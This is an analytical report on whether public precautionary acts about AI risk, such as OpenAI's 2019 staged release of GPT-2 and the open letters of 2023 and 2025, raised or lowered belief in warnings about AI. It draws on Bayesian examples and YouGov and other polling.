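# Do visible precautionary actions strengthen or discredit the case for AI risk?

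## What the question asks and how belief has been measured

Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction or harm on a comparable scale, a possibility usually called catastrophic risk. Since 2019, some people who take this risk seriously have acted on it publicly. That year, OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model and released weaker versions first while it watched for misuse, a procedure called staged release. In 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on some AI development. In 2026, companies withheld frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), researchers resigned with public warnings, and there were calls for the whole industry to slow down.

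Each of these is a visible precautionary action, meaning a public step that someone takes, or that many people believe someone took, to avoid a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The definition includes what people believe because motives are often disputed. If newspapers attribute a decision to fear of AI, the decision can change opinion even if fear had little to do with it. A safety test that a company runs but never mentions is also a precaution, but nobody outside the company can react to it.

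The question is whether visible precautionary actions have made people more likely to believe warnings about AI risk, or less likely. Polls measure the general public's views. For elites, meaning legislators, officials, executives, journalists and AI researchers, the evidence has to come from expert surveys, public statements and the decisions they make.

### How a precaution could persuade, and how it could discredit

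A precautionary action can persuade people because it involves a sacrifice that someone who did not believe the warning would be unlikely to make. Economists call such an action a costly signal. A chief executive who says a product might be dangerous gives up nothing, and may even sell more of it. But if the executive shelves the product, the company loses revenue and perhaps customers to a rival, so onlookers have some reason to think the fear is sincere. Sincere people can still be wrong, so the sacrifice is evidence of danger only if the executive also understands the technology. Even without thinking about the sacrifice, people who have never considered whether AI is dangerous may take a resignation or an emergency letter as a cue that something is wrong, much as drivers slow down when the cars ahead brake.

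Visible precautions could also discredit the case for AI risk in several ways. If no visible harm follows a warning, people may respond less to the next one, which is called the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. They may suspect that a company calls a model "too dangerous to release" to advertise it, or that it asks for strict rules as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. They may also accept or reject the warning according to which political side they associate with it. A reaction such as a week of jokes on social media counts as backlash only if it measurably reduces belief, trust or policy support, or produces organised opposition.

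### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for how far an observer ought to move. It takes the belief the observer started with and weighs it by how probable the new evidence would be in two possible worlds, one where the danger is real and one where it is not:

P(danger | act) = P(danger) × P(act | danger) ÷ [P(danger) × P(act | danger) + P(no danger) × P(act | no danger)]

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a company then withholds a model. The observer thinks the company had a 60% chance of doing this if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it is not. The chance that the danger is real and the company withholds the model is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. The total chance that the company withholds the model is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.33. The observer's belief that the danger is real therefore rises from 10% to 0.06 / 0.33, or about 18%.

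A more cynical observer thinks the company would have withheld the model for publicity even if the risk weren't real, so the chance is 0.6 either way and belief stays at 10%. Another observer thinks withholding the model hurt the company so much that it would almost never do so without cause. The chance is then 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.05 if it isn't, and belief rises to 57%.

Then time passes and no harm appears. This outcome is certain if there is no danger. If the danger is real, the outcome has an assumed probability of 0.7, because the harm may take longer to appear. Every observer therefore becomes less confident that the danger is real, though they start from different levels of confidence.

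| What the observer thinks of the act | Chance of the act if danger is real, and if not | Belief at the start | Belief after the act | Belief after no harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely if the danger is real | 0.6 and 0.3 | 10% | 18% | 13% |
| Would happen anyway, for publicity | 0.6 and 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Too costly to do without cause | 0.6 and 0.05 | 10% | 57% | 48% |

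The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how a quiet year need not wipe out what the act gained, since the observer who ends at 13% is still above the starting point. A second such year would bring that observer just below it, to a little under 10%. For the observer who saw a costly act, it would take seven quiet years to wipe out the gain.

The uneventful year, not the act, lowers the cynic's belief from 10% to 7%. Someone who watched the same year pass without hearing of the act should also end at 7%. For the act itself to lower belief, observers must think it more likely in the world without danger, as they might if they suspect that companies with dull products are the ones that advertise them as dangerous. If the first row's numbers were reversed, so that the act had a probability of 0.3 with danger and 0.6 without it, the act alone would lower belief from 10% to 5%.

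The 0.7 is based on the assumption that the precaution had no part in the quiet year. If withholding the model prevented the harm, a quiet year is just as likely with a real danger as without one, and the observer at 18% should stay there. People who overlook this will mistake a successful precaution for a false alarm.

These calculations help show where people who see the same act disagree, even though nobody does them in practice. The disagreement is mostly about how likely the act would have been if there were no danger, which the standard poll question on AI and extinction does not measure.

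### Belief, salience, trust and policy

Four outcomes should be kept separate. Risk perception is how likely or serious people judge a danger to be. Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns. Messenger trust is how honest and competent people believe the source of a warning to be. Policy support is backing for a particular rule, pause or ban.

For AI, the gap between risk perception and salience is very wide. The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly two thirds of those who ranked AI highly therefore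 did not think extinction likely, though this estimate relies on rounded figures. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. If Jain is right, a dramatic precaution could matter a good deal by moving AI up people's list of concerns, and a poll that asked only about belief would not detect that change.

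Many people want rules for AI without fearing that it will kill everyone. In a spring 2026 survey, YouGov (2026) found that 75% of American adult citizens wanted AI to be more regulated, while 45% were concerned about it ending the human race, so at least 30% of the sample wanted more regulation without reporting that concern. In research by Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, respondents backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A rise in support for regulation after a public warning is therefore weak evidence that people believed the warning.

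The same firm, Engagious, also tested a message that bears on messenger trust. It told respondents to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious tested only words, so the result doesn't show whether conservatives would respond to a company that visibly gave something up. Messenger trust is also easily confused with trust in AI systems, which pollsters measure more often. In YouGov's spring survey, for example, 47% of respondents said they trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but their answers don't measure how they regard the people who warn about it.

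A single act can move belief and trust in opposite directions, so a poll that asks about only one would miss part of the effect. An observer in the worked example might think the company equally likely to be careful or publicity-seeking. A careful company withholds its model with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not, while a publicity-seeking one withholds with probability 0.6 either way. When the company withholds its model, the observer's belief in the danger rises from 10% to 13%, but confidence that the company is careful falls from 50% to 35%, because publicity-seekers withhold models more often. After a quiet year, belief in the danger is at 9%, slightly below where it began, and confidence in the company is still about 35%.

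### The YouGov series

Long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, and most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. Since April 2023, the polling firm YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". This question is the closest thing to a common measure of risk perception.

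The first figures come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023). On 3 April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. YouGov ran a second, smaller poll a few days later and repeated the question that November. The December 2024 figure comes from a YouGov survey reported in Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and both 2025 figures are from YouGov (2025).

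| When | Whom YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | national sample | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |
| September 2026 (published) | national sample | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

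Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose almost to its earlier level. A further YouGov figure of 39% for 2024, cited in New Humanist, is consistent with the decline. Some of the changes in the table could be due to chance. The spring 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.8 points, and two polls of that size have to differ by about five and a half points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 43% to 36% is well above that threshold, especially since the earlier poll had a larger sample. The rise from 37% to 43% is only just above it, and the difference between 43% and 45% is too small to distinguish from chance.

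The split by ideology is more striking than the national totals. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Conservatives were as worried after three years of letters, resignations and withheld models as they were before, while liberals became much more worried. Since conservatives' concern did not fall overall, this is not backlash among them in the sense defined above. The pattern roughly fits the partisan prediction, with the warnings persuading only one side. The same pattern would also appear if liberals had soured on AI for reasons unrelated to the warnings, or if the people who call themselves liberal had changed. The national total fell to 36% between the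 two dates, so very probably one or both groups dipped and recovered, but a comparison of endpoints cannot show which.

### What the question does and does not capture

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The poll asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An alien invasion ranked last, at 25%, and one in ten Americans was concerned about all nine. Some people evidently say they are concerned about nearly any threat a pollster names, so changes in the AI figure are easier to interpret than its level.

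The question of how "concerned" people are is ambiguous, as a commenter noted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*. One respondent may allow for how improbable the event is. Another may think mainly of how terrible it would be, and could answer "very concerned" while giving it one chance in a million. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 adults on 14 April 2023 to replicate and extend YouGov's poll. Its survey asked about the risk of extinction within ten and within fifty years, which is closer to a question about probability.

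Respondents' answers are not very logical either. In early 2026 YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so, although AI is a technology and concern about technology in general should be at least as common. This difference could be chance, but in the April 2023 poll, too, fewer people were concerned about humanity ending from any cause (43%) than about AI ending it. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general case that contains it.

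The measured level of belief depends on how the question is worded. In October 2025 YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central (2025) reported the results under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, at least a tenth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. YouGov's question did not specify how AI would destroy humanity, so these respondents may have been thinking of people using AI to do terrible things, which does not require superhuman AI. In a survey by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Americans cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

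Answers to the extinction question in this series did not depend much on the questions around it, though the question may have other flaws. In the first poll, it came just after a question about the pause letter, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics thought this might have primed respondents. For the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, began with the chances of humanity ending from any cause, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did). Concern was again 46%.

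### Attributing a change to one event

If concern is higher in a poll taken after a public act than in one taken before it, several things besides the act could explain the difference.

YouGov draws a fresh sample each time, and some of its polls cover all adults while others cover only citizens. The gaps between readings are long, in one case a whole year, and they do not line up with the events. The worst gap is at the start, because YouGov took its first reading shortly after the pause letter came out and none just before. The 46% of April 2023 may already include the letter's effect, so the series cannot show how large that effect was, or even its direction. Britain does have figures from before and after the letter. New Humanist reports that the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. But ChatGPT also reached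 the public in that interval, and tens of millions of people tried a capable chatbot for the first time.

New models are the most persistent rival explanation for a rise in worry after a precautionary action, because such actions tend to cluster around them. A company withholds a model when it has just built a powerful one, and people sign open letters when the technology has just surprised them. Anyone who grows worried at that time could be reacting to the warning or to the technology itself.

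Worry about AI has also risen slowly, from 68% of Americans worried about its increased use in 2023 to 73% in June 2026, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) likewise describes both general concern and worry about job loss growing over the years. Answers to the extinction question can also change quickly with no obvious trigger. YouGov reported the six-point rise between March and June 2025 without tying it to any event. If the same rise had followed a famous resignation, many people would have taken it as proof that the resignation changed minds.

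Events in 2026 show how hard it is to separate fear of AI from other grievances against AI companies. The AI researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned publicly in February, and Fortune (2026) observed that opinion on data centers turned at almost exactly the same time. Three independent trackers found that Americans, who had been split roughly evenly three ways, moved into majority opposition in February and March. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers put odds on human extinction. By then, 77% of respondents in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Fortune were worried about rising electricity rates. People who already blame AI companies for their power bills may be readier to believe the worst about AI, and no national opinion poll in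 September could separate the two grievances.

A better design is to tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents about an act, tell the other half nothing about it, and compare their answers. This removes the problem of timing, but it measures only the effect of reading a sentence or two in a survey. Another is to interview the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 American adults about AI in June and July 2026, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its previous wave in February and March. Any change in the answers of those 1,241 people can't be due to a different mix of respondents, but it could be due to anything else that happened between the two waves.

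## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. The model had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. In the best-known sample, OpenAI supplied two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story featuring a biologist from the University of La Paz. No earlier model had written so coherently, but GPT-2 was still far from reliable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonably good, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

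AI researchers normally publish their models so that others can check and build on them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes but published only the smallest, without the training data or training code. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. These are harms caused by people misusing a tool, and they are far less severe than the catastrophes that discussions of catastrophic AI risk concern.

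### Four releases and two reports

OpenAI released the versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest over almost nine months. The larger versions, which had more parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), generally wrote better.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI said about misuse at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Malicious uses are possible, especially with larger versions |
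| May | 355 million | Risk is higher than with the smallest version, but substantially lower than with the largest |
| August | 774 million | No malicious attempts found so far |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

In its February post, OpenAI said only that it would not release the trained model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" did not appear until an update in May, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described as a revision of OpenAI's stance. By November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the process as though OpenAI had chosen a staged release from the start. So journalists who reported in February that OpenAI was refusing to release its model were reporting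 what OpenAI had announced.

The report by Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, is the main evidence on misuse. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse, no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and few explicit plans to misuse the model. These people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. By November, Solaiman and colleagues judged the threat from less skilled actors to be less immediate than OpenAI had previously thought. They also believed that press attention to the February announcement had prompted the discussions, which would mean that the precaution itself created some of the interest in misuse that OpenAI was monitoring.

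OpenAI could not detect all misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Outside partners had also shown that misuse was feasible. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on four kinds of extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for each. In Cornell research that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 news articles credible after a person had picked out the better ones, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Readers rated the largest version only slightly more credible than the next size down, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72, and OpenAI cited that small gap as a reason for releasing the largest version.

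### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's February post cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called its release decision an experiment, and added that OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people now attach to GPT-2. That phrase appeared the following day in the headline of an Independent article, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). The headline attributes the judgement to OpenAI, but none of the OpenAI statements that Cockburn quotes is that strong. This is an early use of the phrase and may not be the first. There appears to be no systematic count of how the press worded the story, so the headline is only an example.

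The headline is a reasonable summary of what OpenAI did, since a lab that withholds a model for fear of misuse presumably does think it too dangerous to release for the time being. But it leaves out OpenAI's doubt, which mattered later. A lab that had called its model "too dangerous to release" would have to explain releasing it after a quiet nine months, while a lab that had said only that the model might be misused and that it was trying out a cautious policy would not.

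### How researchers received it

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching group fast.ai described the reaction in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Most people responded with amazement and concern, he wrote, but academics who worked on language technology were largely negative. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype.

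The main study of the episode, Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is an Oxford doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It explains well why people so readily accused OpenAI of hype. A lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also calling it new, and scientists get credit for novelty. University researchers already felt that company labs took too much of that credit. OpenAI was also raising capital in 2019 as it moved away from being a non-profit, and it had briefed a handful of journalists on the work before other scientists knew about it. One researcher whom Shevlane quotes thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had explained itself badly and to the wrong audience, the media. A simple count of supporters and critics would not capture this mixed view.

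Others objected that OpenAI was closing off science. Many researchers saw GPT-2's safety as a research question they were well placed to answer, but by August OpenAI had named only four partner groups with access to the larger versions. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that withholding the model was the biggest danger, because researchers could not prepare defences without it. His team built a similar model, Grover, and found that it could identify text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. A member of OpenAI's policy team replied, in effect, that AI researchers could help with detection but knew nothing about how someone might use such a model to topple a government.

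OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless labs considered misuse before releasing models. *This AI is so good at writing*, an article reproduced by Stanford CIS, reported that the law professor Ryan Calo thought the decision made sense, although OpenAI had thanked him for comments on drafts of its announcement. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped develop Grover and held back its larger versions, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

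### Replication and imitation

OpenAI said in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that it hoped only to limit how many could do so at first and gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced them. Shevlane estimates that the computing cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and Google's cloud service gave some of these groups free access because it wanted researchers to use its chips.

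One of them was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich. In June he announced that he had replicated the largest version and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. His copy later turned out to be much weaker than the original. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him and described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy accepted some of this but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Buck told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that the field needed a habit of caution before far more powerful systems arrived. This argument persuaded Leahy not to publish.

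On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a model whose performance fell between that of OpenAI's two largest versions. In September, the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months.

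The policy succeeded partly in that other companies copied it. Hugging Face, an AI company committed to open publication, held back its own larger model until OpenAI had released the equivalent. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, citing respect for colleagues, although it said people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and did not release the trained version, which a senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. That employee had an interest in the explanation, but AI21's own statement shows that at least one company changed its behavior without being persuaded by the warning.

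### Was it a false alarm?

OpenAI's announcement claimed both that people might do serious harm with GPT-2 and that labs should practise careful release before they have a model that needs it. People who disagree about whether GPT-2 was a false alarm often have different claims in mind.

The misuse reports count against the claim about harm, at least for unskilled users in the short run. OpenAI's caution can explain only part of the lack of observed misuse, because anyone could download the Brown students' model for about the last eleven weeks before OpenAI's final release, and OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse. But the reports contain little about governments, and they cover only the period before the full model became public. OpenAI had also never forecast great harm, only that misuse was possible. It was too worried about amateurs, as it more or less admitted in its own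 report, and "false alarm" is fair to that extent.

OpenAI staff also defended the staged release as a rehearsal for a time when precautions would matter more. The senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said OpenAI withheld the model partly to prevent misuse and partly as a symbolic act. Cameron argued that if labs did not start changing their habits while it would "seem like a big joke", they would not be ready five years later, when it would be very important. Clark similarly told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. A sensible rehearsal uses a model that is probably harmless, so the lack of harm afterward does not show that the rehearsal was a mistake. It would have been a mistake if other labs had ignored it, if nobody had learned from it, or if it had made later warnings too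 hard to believe. Other labs did not ignore it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might still set a precedent.

The loss of credibility is harder to assess. The best defence against the charge of a false alarm is that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to set a precedent. But a lab with that motive may well withhold a model even when the danger is slight, so this defence also makes the withholding weaker evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. A precaution taken as practice does not make people distrust later warnings as long as they know it is practice. OpenAI's post did call the decision an experiment, but someone who read only the Independent's headline would have thought the model was dangerous.

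### Later uses of the episode

OpenAI built on the experience with its next models. In June 2020 it announced that customers would use GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, over the internet without receiving a copy. OpenAI could then see what people did with the model and cut off those who broke its rules. A member of the policy team described this to Shevlane as "unfinished business from GPT-2". In 2021 OpenAI used staged release for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and learned that people were using it to steer image generators. OpenAI had given little thought to this use, and staged release is supposed to make such discoveries possible.

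Other researchers later treated the staged release as a precedent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) presents the release of the small GPT-2 as an attempt to give researchers time to test for bias and society time to prepare for misuse. It recommends that outsiders audit models during a staged release, and that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. Having a third party choose would address the 2019 complaint that OpenAI alone had decided who could study GPT-2.

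Sceptics argue that because a lab called GPT-2 dangerous and little happened, the next such warning deserves less weight. When applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in 2026, this argument has some force as a reason to doubt the people giving the warning, because three of the people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. Someone who thinks they raised the alarm too early in 2019 may reasonably ask for more evidence the next time. But GPT-2's harmlessness is not evidence about what a far more capable model can do, and finding that out requires testing the newer model. Critics would also need to consider how tentative the original warning was, which is hard to do if they know it only as "too dangerous to release". Nobody seems to have counted how often people have made this argument or how many listeners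 it has persuaded.

Among elites, the episode changed conduct more clearly than belief. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other groups, held a dinner at which researchers and managers discussed whether company labs should check for malicious uses before publishing. They did not agree, but a leader at one major lab left eager to explore adding such a check. Cameron argued that the attention to GPT-2 had made it harder for companies to present every new model as purely good news. In June OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text, so some legislators at least heard the warning. Many academic researchers, however, thought OpenAI had exaggerated. Shevlane's interviews explain their reasons well but cannot show how common that view was or how long it lasted. No poll measured the effect on the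 public, and YouGov did not begin asking Americans about AI and human extinction until four years later.

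## The open letters of 2023 and 2025

Technology leaders and AI researchers began publishing open letters in 2023. Pollsters asked about them almost at once, so there is far more evidence on how the public received them than for GPT-2. The three main texts are the March 2023 pause letter, a May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, and an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Between the first two, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google to warn about AI.

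### Three texts and a resignation

OpenAI released its model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

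Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed the letter early on, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The letter listed several worries, including propaganda, job losses, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It did not use the word "extinction". Many signatories did not share the worry about extinction, and the wording let them sign anyway, so the total should not be read as a count of people worried about catastrophic risk.

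Signing also required little sacrifice, because most signatories were asking other people to stop work. The molecular biologists who called for a moratorium on gene splicing in 1974 offered to stop their own. The labs could have shown concern by giving something up, as a pause would have required, but none paused.

Hinton gave up more by resigning in early May than he would have by signing a letter, though at 75 he probably gave up less than a younger researcher would have. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he resigned so that he could speak freely about the risks, and he has put the chance of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI at 50%. Few people were better placed to judge the technology. He had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and would later win a Nobel Prize.

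On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction was the only AI risk it named, so concern about jobs alone was not a reason to sign. But the statement contained no request for a pause, a law or anything else that would have cost the companies money, which helps explain why the heads of three competing labs were all willing to sign it.

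The third text, a statement the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and included evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 50,000 people signed early on, and the count later passed 134,000.

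Even the signatories described the proposal differently. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. In a national poll that the Institute released on the same day as the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That is too strong, because people who did not support unregulated development may want only some rules, or have no opinion. The poll also cannot show whether the statement changed anyone's mind, because the two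 came out together. By late 2026 no government had adopted the prohibition.

### How many people wanted a pause

The most widely quoted figure on the pause letter comes from YouGov's 3 April poll of 20,810 people, which also provided the first reading on extinction. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69%, with 13% opposed and 18% unsure. The large sample keeps random error small, but respondents heard only the case for a pause and were told that many important people supported it.

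Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral wording later that month, telling people that some technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed with them. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and were not typical of the US population. Rethink Priorities therefore used a statistical model to estimate how people of each age, sex, education, party and so on would answer, and weighted those estimates by each group's share of the population. This method corrects for having too many graduates, for example, but not for leaving out people who are never online.

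YouGov's second poll that April suggests that wording doesn't explain the whole gap between 69% and 51%. YouGov tried three wordings, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signatories and another of which included a short statement of the case against a pause. Support was between 58% and 61% for all three. The 69% figure was therefore probably due in part to who answered that day or to where the question came in the questionnaire, and some of Rethink Priorities' respondents may have chosen "neutral" because it was offered.

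YouGov's second poll also comes closest to testing whether the signatures themselves persuaded anybody. The wording that mentioned them did not win clearly more support than the others, which suggests that they did not have a large effect. However, the poll had only 1,000 respondents and could have missed an effect of a few points.

Answer options can affect poll results more than the arguments do. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, asked 300 Prolific users whether labs should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4. They could answer yes, no or maybe, and only 24% said yes. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) covers some 28 surveys and includes another version of the question, in which the pause would be legally binding.

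| Poll, 2023 | What respondents heard or could answer | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | More than 1,000 leaders signed, citing profound risks | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Three different wordings | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Some leaders signed, others disagree | 51% | 25% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
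| Existential Risk Observatory, April | Yes, no or maybe | 24% | 39% |

In every poll except the last, in which 37% chose "maybe", many more people supported a pause than opposed it. No pollster asked a comparable question before the letter came out, so these polls do not show that the letter created this support. Many respondents may have formed an opinion only when the pollster described the letter to them. The AI Policy Institute also campaigns for caution, as AI Impacts points out.

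Support for a pause appears somewhat linked to belief in the danger. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) found in the Rethink Priorities data that people were more likely to support a pause if they worried more about AI, expected more harm from it, or thought it more likely to cause extinction within fifty years. Worry and perceived extinction risk did not reliably predict support for regulation by a federal agency. Someone who supports a pause is therefore somewhat more likely to believe the warnings than someone who only supports regulation. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support regulation, but party made no clear difference to support for a pause.

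### Public belief before and after

In January 2023, before the pause letter, Monmouth University asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question in April, after the letter, and 70% were in favour. The 15-point difference is more likely to come from differences between the polls than from a change in opinion. They reached different people and described AI differently; Monmouth, for instance, spoke of "computers that can think for themselves". Monmouth also found that only 9% of people expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48%, and it would be strange for people to become so much more hopeful about AI and so much keener to regulate it in three months.

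Comparing polls by a single organisation avoids some of this trouble. Rethink Priorities ran another poll of 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June, after Hinton had left Google and a few days after the extinction statement. The share of Americans who worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives fell from 72% in April to 68% in June. A randomly chosen person from the June poll had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, where 50% would mean no change. So two of the best-known warnings about AI made almost no difference to everyday worry, at least in the first few days or weeks. The poll cannot show whether they affected people's beliefs about extinction, because Rethink Priorities had changed that question.

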